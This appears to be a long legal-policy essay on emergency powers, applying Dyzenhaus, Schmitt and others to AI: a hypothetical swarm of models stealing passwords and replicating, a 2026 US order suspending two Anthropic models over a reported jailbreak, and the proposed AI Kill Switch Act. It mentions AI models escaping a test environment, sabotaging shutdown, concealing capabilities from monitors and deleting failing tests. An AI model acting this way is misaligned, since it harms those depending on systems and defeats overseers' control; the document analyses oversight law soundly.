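Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), objects that if legislatures usually protect officials who broke the law in an emergency, later officials will come to expect the same protection, and the uncertainty that Gross relies on will disappear.

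Dyzenhaus wants emergency action to stay under the rule of law. For him, this means that officials need a statute to authorize their actions but must also respect principles such as the right to a fair hearing, and judges must be able to check that they do. He calls a situation with no legal limits on officials a "black hole" and one with limits that barely restrain them a "grey hole". He thinks grey holes do more damage because they make arbitrary power look lawful.

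Dyzenhaus's example is South Africa under apartheid. A law from the 1960s let the police detain people for interrogation for up to 90 days. Two judges held that the police could not deprive one detainee, Albie Sachs, of reading material, because that would punish a man whom no court had convicted. The country's highest court overruled them. Dyzenhaus argues that this decision helped convince the security forces that they could torture detainees with impunity. Detainees had almost no protection, even though Parliament had passed the law and judges had reviewed its use.

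This warning is useful to anyone drafting an emergency law, but less useful to a mayor who has no law to use. Dyzenhaus asks how to use law when there is time to think beforehand, and he sets aside emergencies for which the legislature has provided nothing. Still, his argument suggests that she should first look for powers that someone such as the fire chief already has, and call a judge if she has an hour. He also notes that the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, whom he admires, accepted that officials might sometimes have to act illegally in an emergency. Dicey did not recommend this as a policy.

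### Whether law can govern an emergency at all

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought that liberal attempts to govern emergencies by law were bound to fail. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in 1922. He argued that nobody can say in advance what an extreme emergency will involve or what will end it, so a constitution can at most indicate who may act. In his view, that person decides without legal limits whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.

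His premise is largely right, and H. L. A. Hart's account of unforeseen cases supports it. But his conclusion does not follow. As the tariff case suggested, a legislature can limit the response to a danger it cannot describe. It can forbid torture, for instance, or end all emergency orders after three days unless it votes to extend them. Dyzenhaus adds that law contains principles as well as precise rules. For example, a duty to do no more damage than necessary applies even to a fire that nobody foresaw.

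Schmitt could reply that whoever commands the soldiers will ignore such limits. That prediction about power is sometimes right, but it failed in South Korea, where President Yoon decided that the country faced an exception and lawmakers reversed him within six hours.

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend a more practical version of Schmitt's view. They agree with him that legislatures "come too late". Before a crisis, legislators have little political reason to prepare for it, even if they could foresee it perfectly. Once it begins, they are too slow to manage it, so they give the executive new powers. Until they do, officials claim inherent authority or find new uses for old statutes.

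The 2008 financial crisis fits much of this pattern. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used a 1932 law to lend to failing firms. The Treasury then asked Congress for about $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets and for very wide discretion over how to spend it. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on September 29, and share prices plunged. Congress passed a revised version the same week.

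Posner and Vermeule think politics restrains presidents more than law does. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush claimed the constitutional power to defy statutes. By 2008 he had lost much of his popularity and credibility, and he deferred to Congress. Posner and Vermeule attribute the change mainly to his political position and reject explanations based on differences in the law.

Posner and Vermeule's account of presidents is plausible, but political restraint works only if voters learn what officials did and care about the people it harmed. It would do little to protect foreign detainees, a weakness David Cole also saw in Ackerman's plan. The events of 2008 also show that a legislature can refuse a frightened executive and change the executive's plan within days, although Posner and Vermeule doubt that the oversight Congress added was worth much.

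Officials in that crisis apparently also thought legality mattered. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* reports that Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, said uneasily that the Fed had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". According to Zaring's summary, Philip Wallach, who wrote a book on the response, argues that a government's legitimacy in a crisis comes from a mixture of legality, legislative endorsement, trust and accountability. On that view, a government with little legal authority may still have some legitimacy, but it needs more of the other three.

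Posner and Vermeule's argument implies that the mayor will probably get away with using the bulldozer, but it gives her much less help in deciding whether she has a right to use it.

### Preparing for a danger nobody named

Legislators can make such a choice less likely by planning for surprises in general. The fastest option is a **catch-all clause** that gives officials weaker powers they can use at once, like the 12-hour evacuation order suggested earlier for unlisted emergencies. The public has agreed to the actions the clause allows, but not to their use against any particular danger.

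However, weak powers may not be enough. An official who finds them inadequate may pretend that a listed emergency has occurred, or renew the weak powers every 12 hours. The law should therefore require a vote before an official uses them again over the same events, as Texas does. A judge must also be able to hear objections while the orders are in force, or the clause could become one of Dyzenhaus's grey holes.

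A **guaranteed legislative session** would address the gap in Locke's account, which lets the ruler decide when the legislature meets. A rule could require the speaker to open a session within 12 hours of any use of the catch-all clause, and could also let a fifth of the members demand one in case officials act without declaring anything. Members would need a way to vote remotely in case police block the doors, as they did in Seoul.

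A legislative session takes several hours to arrange, but it lets representatives consent to a response to the actual danger instead of an imagined one. Their consent would be hasty, and they would know little beyond what officials had told them. Powers approved this way should last only a few days, with a fuller debate before any extension.

Bills drafted in advance, like Britain's influenza bill, would make a short session more productive. But legislators would still have to meet and pass them, and they wouldn't have consented to anything until they did. A draft can also mislead members, because a finished bill written for another danger is easier to pass than a rough one that fits. Short separate bills, such as one on inspections and another on compensation, would let members adopt only what they needed.

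Officials can also choose temporary measures that leave the larger decision open, such as suspending an AI model while keeping a copy. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a danger is real, a needless deletion would do 50 units of harm, and failing to act on a real danger would do 100. The expected harm is 0.7 × 50 = 35 from deleting the model at once and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from doing nothing.

A 12-hour suspension might cause a loss of 2, prevent 80 percent of the harm, and give investigators time to learn whether the danger was real. Its expected loss would be 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8. If it prevented only 10 percent of the harm, the expected loss would be 2 + 0.3 × 90 = 29, barely better than doing nothing. A temporary measure is therefore a poor choice against a danger it cannot contain. It needs legal authority like any other order, but it leaves more of the decision to legislators when they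 meet.

**Scheduled revision** may help officials handle later surprises, though not the first. Officials could rehearse an emergency every year and publish the cases in which no trigger fitted. The legislature would then have six months to vote on changes, and the vote would renew its consent to a specific text. Wallach, writing in Law & Liberty, finds the improvisation of March 2008 understandable but criticizes the persistent failure to define clear principles for responding to the crisis.

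Legislators may neglect these votes, as Congress neglected its six-month reviews of national emergencies. To prevent that, the catch-all clause could lapse if they missed one. Publishing the gaps would also reveal them to attackers, so some details might have to stay secret. That secrecy would weaken the consent.

### Many small models acting together

Suppose a legislature has put all these provisions into its AI law. The technology secretary may suspend any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if it threatens essential services. For other AI dangers, a catch-all clause gives her powers that last 12 hours. She may order companies to keep their records and to disconnect AI systems taking part in an attack, but she may not order them to delete anything. The legislature must meet within 12 hours of her first order, and the government has already published a draft bill on suspending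 groups of models.

Businesses use 40,000 copies of three small models to order supplies. Each model took about 10²⁵ operations to train. One night, copies begin passing one another stolen passwords and using them to rent servers, where they start more copies. No single copy does much damage, but together they overload the payment system that pharmacies use to buy medicines.

| Hour | Decision | Claim to earlier public consent |
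|---|---|---|
| 0 | The payment company blocks suspicious accounts | Not needed, because its contracts allow this |
| 1 | The secretary considers suspending the three models under her main power | None |
| 2 | She orders companies to keep records and disconnect 6,000 copies that investigators have seen attacking | Strong |
| 5 | She considers disconnecting the other 34,000 business copies | Doubtful |
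| 8 | She considers cutting the power to a data centre | None |
| 11 | The legislature meets and passes an amended version of the bill | None, but legislators give new consent |

At hour 1, one of the secretary's lawyers suggests adding up the training computation of every copy. That gives 40,000 × 10²⁵ = 4 × 10²⁹ operations, far above the threshold. But copying a model involves no further training, and training the three models took 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total, less than a third of the threshold. If the secretary accepted the lawyer's sum, she would stretch the law to cover businesses that had relied on the published threshold.

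The orders at hour 2 have a much better basis. Nobody had foreseen a swarm of small models, but the legislature had openly agreed to these two actions for dangers it could not identify in advance.

The other 34,000 copies are harder to deal with because they have not attacked anything. If 2,000 more were joining the attack every hour, the secretary could argue that the rest soon would, but the clause covers only systems already taking part. She could ask the owners to switch their copies off, which needs no special power, and extend the order as investigators identified more attackers.

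By hour 8, most of the new copies are running in one data centre whose owner does not answer the phone. Cutting the centre's power would stop them but also cut off the emergency phone line for two towns. The law does not mention electricity. Locke would let the secretary act if it served the public good and the legislature could not meet in time. Gross would require her to announce that she was breaking the law and to accept the risk of prosecution. Under Dyzenhaus's approach, she would go to a judge or turn to any existing law on electricity supply. Posner and Vermeule would expect her to cut the power and find an old statute to justify it.

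The legislature will meet in three hours, so she should wait if pharmacies have enough medicine in stock. If patients would die in those three hours, she may be right to act, but she could not claim that the public had authorized it. Her only defense would be that she had done as little damage as possible, immediately admitted what she had done and submitted to the legislature's judgment.

At hour 11, the members vote to suspend the three models for five days and compensate the businesses, but refuse to allow deletion. Their vote gives the secretary authority from then on. If she had already cut the power, they could protect her from prosecution, but the two towns would still not have agreed beforehand to lose their emergency line. Residents who could not call an ambulance should still be able to claim compensation. If the secretary ordered the models' deletion the next day, her case would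 be even weaker than for the power cut, because the members would have already considered and refused that power.

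## The US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, faced a choice much like the imagined technology secretary's. He wanted to restrict an AI model that the public was already using, and Congress had passed no law for that purpose. He used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

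### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, and smaller AI systems monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked dangerous. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test these safeguards. A person close to the company said the US government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

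At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a Commerce Department licence. The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026) and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

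On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, but kept Fable 5 blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Two accounts of the weakness

The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

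David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem. He considered the weakness grave because the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the unrestricted abilities of Mythos 5.

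Anthropic called the weakness narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen the method reveal only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. According to CEPA (2026), Anthropic also denied that officials had genuinely sought its cooperation and described a 90-minute ultimatum. Both versions may be partly true, because officials could regard a 90-minute demand as a fair last warning while the company saw no real chance to respond.

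Later evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. The company tested eight other models, most of them older or weaker, and all eight reproduced the report's one demonstration of an exploit. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon findings, thought the requests supported defensive work, although Anthropic had asked for her opinion. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

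How much this comparison matters depends on what the government was trying to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government could restrict only models that add to what attackers can already do, or any model with a dangerous ability. If only added danger counts, Anthropic's tests are a strong defence. If the ability itself counts, the tests suggest officials should have restricted the other models too, which they reportedly had no plans to do. Officials could still answer that a narrow way around the safeguards might lead to a broader one, and that the other models had no Mythos-level abilities behind their safeguards. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no general way around them.

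### The legal grounds

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

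The department can impose such a requirement through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled chip designs to a French engineer in California counts as an export to France.

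The military intelligence rule fits the order poorly, because it names particular countries and the order covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. As for the 2018 Act, four House members from both parties asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the Act's process of interagency review and public notice for identifying an emerging technology.

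### Whether using a model remotely is an export

People use Fable 5 by sending it text over the internet and getting an answer. The model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute answers, stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

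The department could reply that foreign users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this is enough, because the deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could themselves be exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

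The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add remote access to the 2018 Act, which covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still pending in Congress in June, so Lutnick was using a power that Lawler thought the department did not have.

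Together with the department's own earlier advice, the vote makes the order look like a stretching of the 2018 law, similar to what happened with the 2001 war authorization. But the vote does not prove that Lutnick lacked the power. Another supporter said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt. One chamber's opinion in 2026 also cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018.

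Congress referred to "emerging" technologies, which left room for inventions it could not yet name, and a powerful AI model may well be one. But Congress listed the actions the department could control. Lutnick's case is therefore weakest on whether the law covers the action, as the case for the president's tariffs was in February.

### The order and the six parts of an advance authorization

| Part | In the June order |
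|---|---|
| Trigger | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published test for when a weakness in a model's safeguards creates one |
| Certifier | The Commerce Department, which also issued the order |
| Permitted actions | Requiring a licence for exports, which the department took to include remote use |
| Limits | Foreign nationals only, though the effect reached everyone |
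| Duration | Until further notice |
| Review | No public comment or required sign-off from other departments beforehand, but possible lawsuits and questions from Congress afterwards |

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". He said such evaluations came from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials might still have thought the risk of such a capable model was unacceptable, but without a published test, outsiders could not check their reasoning.

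Kessler also said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. One department could therefore impose the restriction alone, although those three would review any licence application from Anthropic.

The order's limits reflected the statute more than the danger. Christakis observes that the order did not restrict an American cybercriminal but blocked a French or British expert defending a hospital. He thinks the administration wanted the models offline for everyone and used the only fast tool available. The government had made a similar distinction between domestic and foreign users in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely at home.

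A fixed deadline like the flood law's 72-hour limit would have ended the order on the evening of Monday, June 15, unless another body extended it. Anthropic's technical staff were due to meet officials in Washington that day, so there would already have been evidence to discuss. Instead, three days later, the four House members were still asking what the evidence was, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide.

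### Whether any public debate had covered such an order

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a much clearer trigger. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule in the Federal Register as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and asked for comments. But the rule covered sending weights abroad, not using a model remotely, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

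The House debate in January 2026 came closer to the danger, when a cosponsor of the bill cited access to "tools designed for offensive cyber operations" as an example of what the bill could stop. But he was talking about people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. No speaker suggested cutting off access for Canadians, let alone Americans.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release, and stated that nothing in the section creating it authorized mandatory licensing. The order did not cancel powers that other laws might give, but somebody who read it on June 11 would hardly have expected a licence requirement on June 12. Amodei had called that week for a government power to block dangerous models, but he wanted it to depend on an outside assessment and to include protection against arbitrary decisions.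 His proposal was also a company's, so it did not establish that the public had consented.

### A fast order without a standard

Lutnick had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If the weakness was as serious as Sacks described, attackers might have used it long before the department could write a regulation. The order destroyed nothing, and Lutnick lifted it after 18 days. Even Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible. Christakis adds that a credible warning of this kind would have put pressure on European officials to act too.

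But the harm from a reversible order still grows each day it stays in force. Suppose a day without the models does 0.5 units of harm and a successful attack would do 100. By the formula used earlier for false alarms, a one-day suspension is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 0.5 percent. An 18-day suspension does 9 units of harm, so the chance would have to be above about 8 percent. The evidence that justified switching the models off on Friday night may therefore not have justified keeping them off until the end of the month.

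Rozenshtein's main criticism is that Lutnick acted through a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts and personal conflicts. The need for speed does not excuse the lack of a standard, because officials could have written one beforehand. Anthropic had announced the hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model in April. The government's testing centre already had agreements to evaluate leading developers' models, but Hoefer argues that it lacked a published rule about which findings would lead to which restrictions.

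A published standard would also have protected Lutnick against suspicion about his motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. In August a federal judge held that the blacklisting violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That ruling concerned a different decision and does not show that the June order was retaliation. But with a published standard, Lutnick could have shown that he would have treated any developer the same way.

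### What followed

The Commerce Department dropped the order after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports. Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended existing work. But the company settled the terms with officials while Fable 5 was offline, and no legislature debated them.

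Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The order was lifted a week later, which removed the immediate harm, so a judge may never decide whether remote use of a model is an export.

After the order, OpenAI limited the June 26 release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the process is now voluntary in name only. OpenAI's cooperation alone does not prove this, but Kessler's testimony to the House supports it. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process.

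The June 2 executive order provided for a threshold and a certifier. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but developers cannot prepare for a rule without knowing what happens to a model that reaches the threshold.

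In November the Commerce Department published a rule on remote access, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on American hardware. It applies to advanced chips and servers, not to AI models. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) links the rule to a scandal involving a former head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

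## Proposed emergency powers over frontier AI

The June order against Anthropic relied on an export law that Congress had not written for AI models. Six weeks later, on July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill written specifically for AI models, the *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so after certain incidents.

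Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that a kill switch for AI can work at many levels, from disconnecting one chip to cutting power to a data centre, or from blocking one internet address to closing off a whole network. A different company may control the switch at each level.

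Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whom the Kill Switch Act covers

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud market prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the revenue test will probably limit the bill mainly to major developers.

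The $100 million threshold would go out of date as quickly as a fixed computation threshold. If the computation needed to match a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the rate mentioned earlier, and cloud prices hold steady, a developer could match today's $300 million model for about $33 million in two years, and the bill would not cover the new model.

The drafters anticipated this and required the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the national security capabilities of AI systems, how developers make their models available, and any other factor the Secretary finds relevant. Regular updates keep the law current, but they also let the official who would use the power decide each year whom it covers. Congress could keep more control by letting the Secretary narrow the definitions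 alone but requiring a new law to widen them. It could not reserve a right to cancel a rule by its own vote, because the Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional in INS v. Chadha (1983).

### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds, and only one requires that someone was harmed.

| Covered incident | Harm required |
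|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a model | None |
| Unintended conduct by a model | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| A model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | None |

The bill's definition of loss of control covers any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if an engineer could switch the model off immediately. This is much wider than the usual meaning, which also requires that the developer or operator cannot readily stop the system. The bill's non-exhaustive examples include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorized access to the model's own weights.

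Suppose a popular model carries out 100 million tasks a day and pursues an unintended goal in one of every ten million. Most of the ten resulting incidents a day would be trivial, such as a coding assistant deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program, but all ten would be covered, so the Secretary could almost always point to one. Requiring an incident would then do little to restrain the Secretary, and the only real limit would be the rule that an order must fit the incident.

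Under the third category, the Secretary could also confirm from a log that a model disabled a monitor, but to find that it concealed an "intention", the Secretary would have to determine what the model intended, which even its developer may not know. A drafter could remove the word "intention" and add a harm requirement to the last two categories, such as a serious risk to life or to an essential service.

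### The order and how a company can challenge it

The Secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of the officials consulted has to agree, and both serve the same president as the Secretary. A single branch of government would therefore certify the emergency and use the powers, as one official does under the Texas evacuation laws. The bill sets no standard of evidence.

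The Secretary could order a company to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. Any action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. But the bill provides that orders "may include" these actions, so the list is not exhaustive. A Secretary might claim that the bill also allows an order to hand over the model's weights. Judges might reject that claim, as they rejected the president's tariffs, but Congress could prevent the dispute by making the list exhaustive.

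A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model did. It must also notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, which the Secretary then verifies. The duty to preserve is one of the bill's best features because it makes an order to delete a model hard to justify and lets the company restart the model if the Secretary was wrong.

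The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the company received an order at noon on Monday and filed its request at noon on Wednesday, the Secretary would have until noon the following Monday to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. During that week, the bill guarantees no review by anyone other than the Secretary, who issued the order.

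The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not clearly require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first, and judges can often suspend an order while they consider a case. But the bill sets no deadline for the court. It also gives this right only to the company, so a hospital that depended on the model could not bring its own challenge under the bill.

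The bill sets no expiry date for orders and does not require Congress to vote on them. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, the finding and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require it to estimate the damage the order caused. Customers get no compensation. Much of the evidence could stay secret, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information laws. The Secretary could still act quickly if orders lapsed after 72 hours unless a judge extended them. For a shutdown that lasted months, Congress could adopt Ackerman's proposal that each renewal require a larger majority than the last.

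### Penalties and a 30-day exception

A company could pay fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue test, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's revenue from the model. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its model would make about $137 million a day, so the fine would be less than 15 percent of what it earned by leaving the model on. The Secretary can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so in an urgent case a lawsuit by the Attorney General would be more useful, because a court could order the company to obey.

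Another provision could seriously weaken the duty to have a working switch. A breach caused by a technical defect does not count as a violation under the bill if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is sensible for a reporting form that fails to upload, but it would apparently also cover a shutdown mechanism that failed during an emergency, and the company would owe nothing if it repaired the mechanism a few weeks later. Regular tests of the switch would help, but the bill does not require them.

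### Four events the bill might miss

According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its most advanced models had broken out of a closed test environment during internal evaluations and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI developers. OpenAI called this "unprecedented." Supporters of the House "kill switch" bill cited the incident as a reason to pass it, but it is not clear that the bill would have applied.

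An incident of any of the four kinds counts only if it takes place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI could have argued that everything its models did was part of a test. The Secretary could have answered that the test ended when the models entered another company's computers, and that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's reading is at least arguable. The posted text is dated July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced, so the sponsors may have settled this wording before they knew of the incident.

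Without the exclusion, any alarming test result could lead to a shutdown, which would give developers a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Congress could keep the exclusion for tests that stay inside systems the developer owns or has permission to use, and end it once a model gets outside those systems.

The bill may also fail to cover unreleased models, because it applies to companies that offer "such technology" to others and earn money from it. If a developer used a new model only internally, a court would have to decide whether the company's sales of other models were enough to bring the new one under the bill.

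The second event is the discovery of a **jailbreak**, a way around a model's safeguards, that nobody has yet used to cause harm. Lutnick's June order responded to a reported weakness of this kind. A jailbreak that researchers find in a test and report is not a covered incident, so the Secretary cannot order anything. Once a criminal uses it to make the model attack a company, the Secretary could say the model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The bill would then allow a shutdown even if the attack failed. The Secretary could therefore be unable to act on a grave weakness until someone exploits it, but able to order a shutdown after a minor misuse.

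The bill does not make its procedures the only way to restrict a model. A Secretary who thought a jailbreak was too dangerous to leave open could still ask the Commerce Department to send another export letter, avoiding the bill's requirements to report to Congress and notify users. A clause requiring any emergency restriction on a frontier model to follow the bill's procedures would prevent this.

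For the third event, suppose a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model for free, and a month later copies of it are attacking banks. The developer may not meet the revenue test, and even if it did, it could not switch off copies on other people's machines. A large cloud company that sells access to the model might be covered, but it could stop only the copies it hosts. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* explains that disconnecting users from a data centre is simple, whereas shutting down software on a local device requires access to that device and can fail if its owner has altered it.

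Lieu may have had only closed models in mind. In *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he points to hacks by "closed-weight models", whose developers do not release the weights. The Secretary could widen the definitions to include publishers of open models, but that would not recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A law dealing with those copies would need to cover the owners of data centres and networks.

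The fourth event is a sudden jump in capability. A developer's weekend training run might produce a model that can break into almost any bank, and the developer might plan to release it on Tuesday. The Secretary would have to wait, because the capability was discovered in a test and nothing has gone wrong yet. The sponsors seem to want a broader power. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident that "has occurred".

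Elsewhere, the bill does address future danger. The Secretary's rules on what companies must be able to do may require a graduated system that applies when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, with measures ranging from slowing a model to suspending it or moving its users to an earlier version. But that provision covers the tools a company must have, and the emergency section does not repeat the "credible risk" wording. Congress could let the Secretary respond to a credible risk with the mildest tools, such as a 24-hour delay to a release, and still require an actual incident for a full shutdown.

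### Other American proposals

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, mainly concerns regular oversight. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later substantial changes to a model as well as the first training run. King explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the government would license private organizations to check whether each of the largest developers has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk.

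King likes this approach because it avoids fixing technical standards in a statute. It could also help an emergency power, since a verifier that already knew a company's systems could judge an incident faster than an outsider could. But developers might favour lenient verifiers, so much would depend on who paid the verifiers and who could take away their licences.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill's sponsors took it from a 269-page discussion draft to a formal bill in seven weeks. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September. Trahan put forward a revised version in November.

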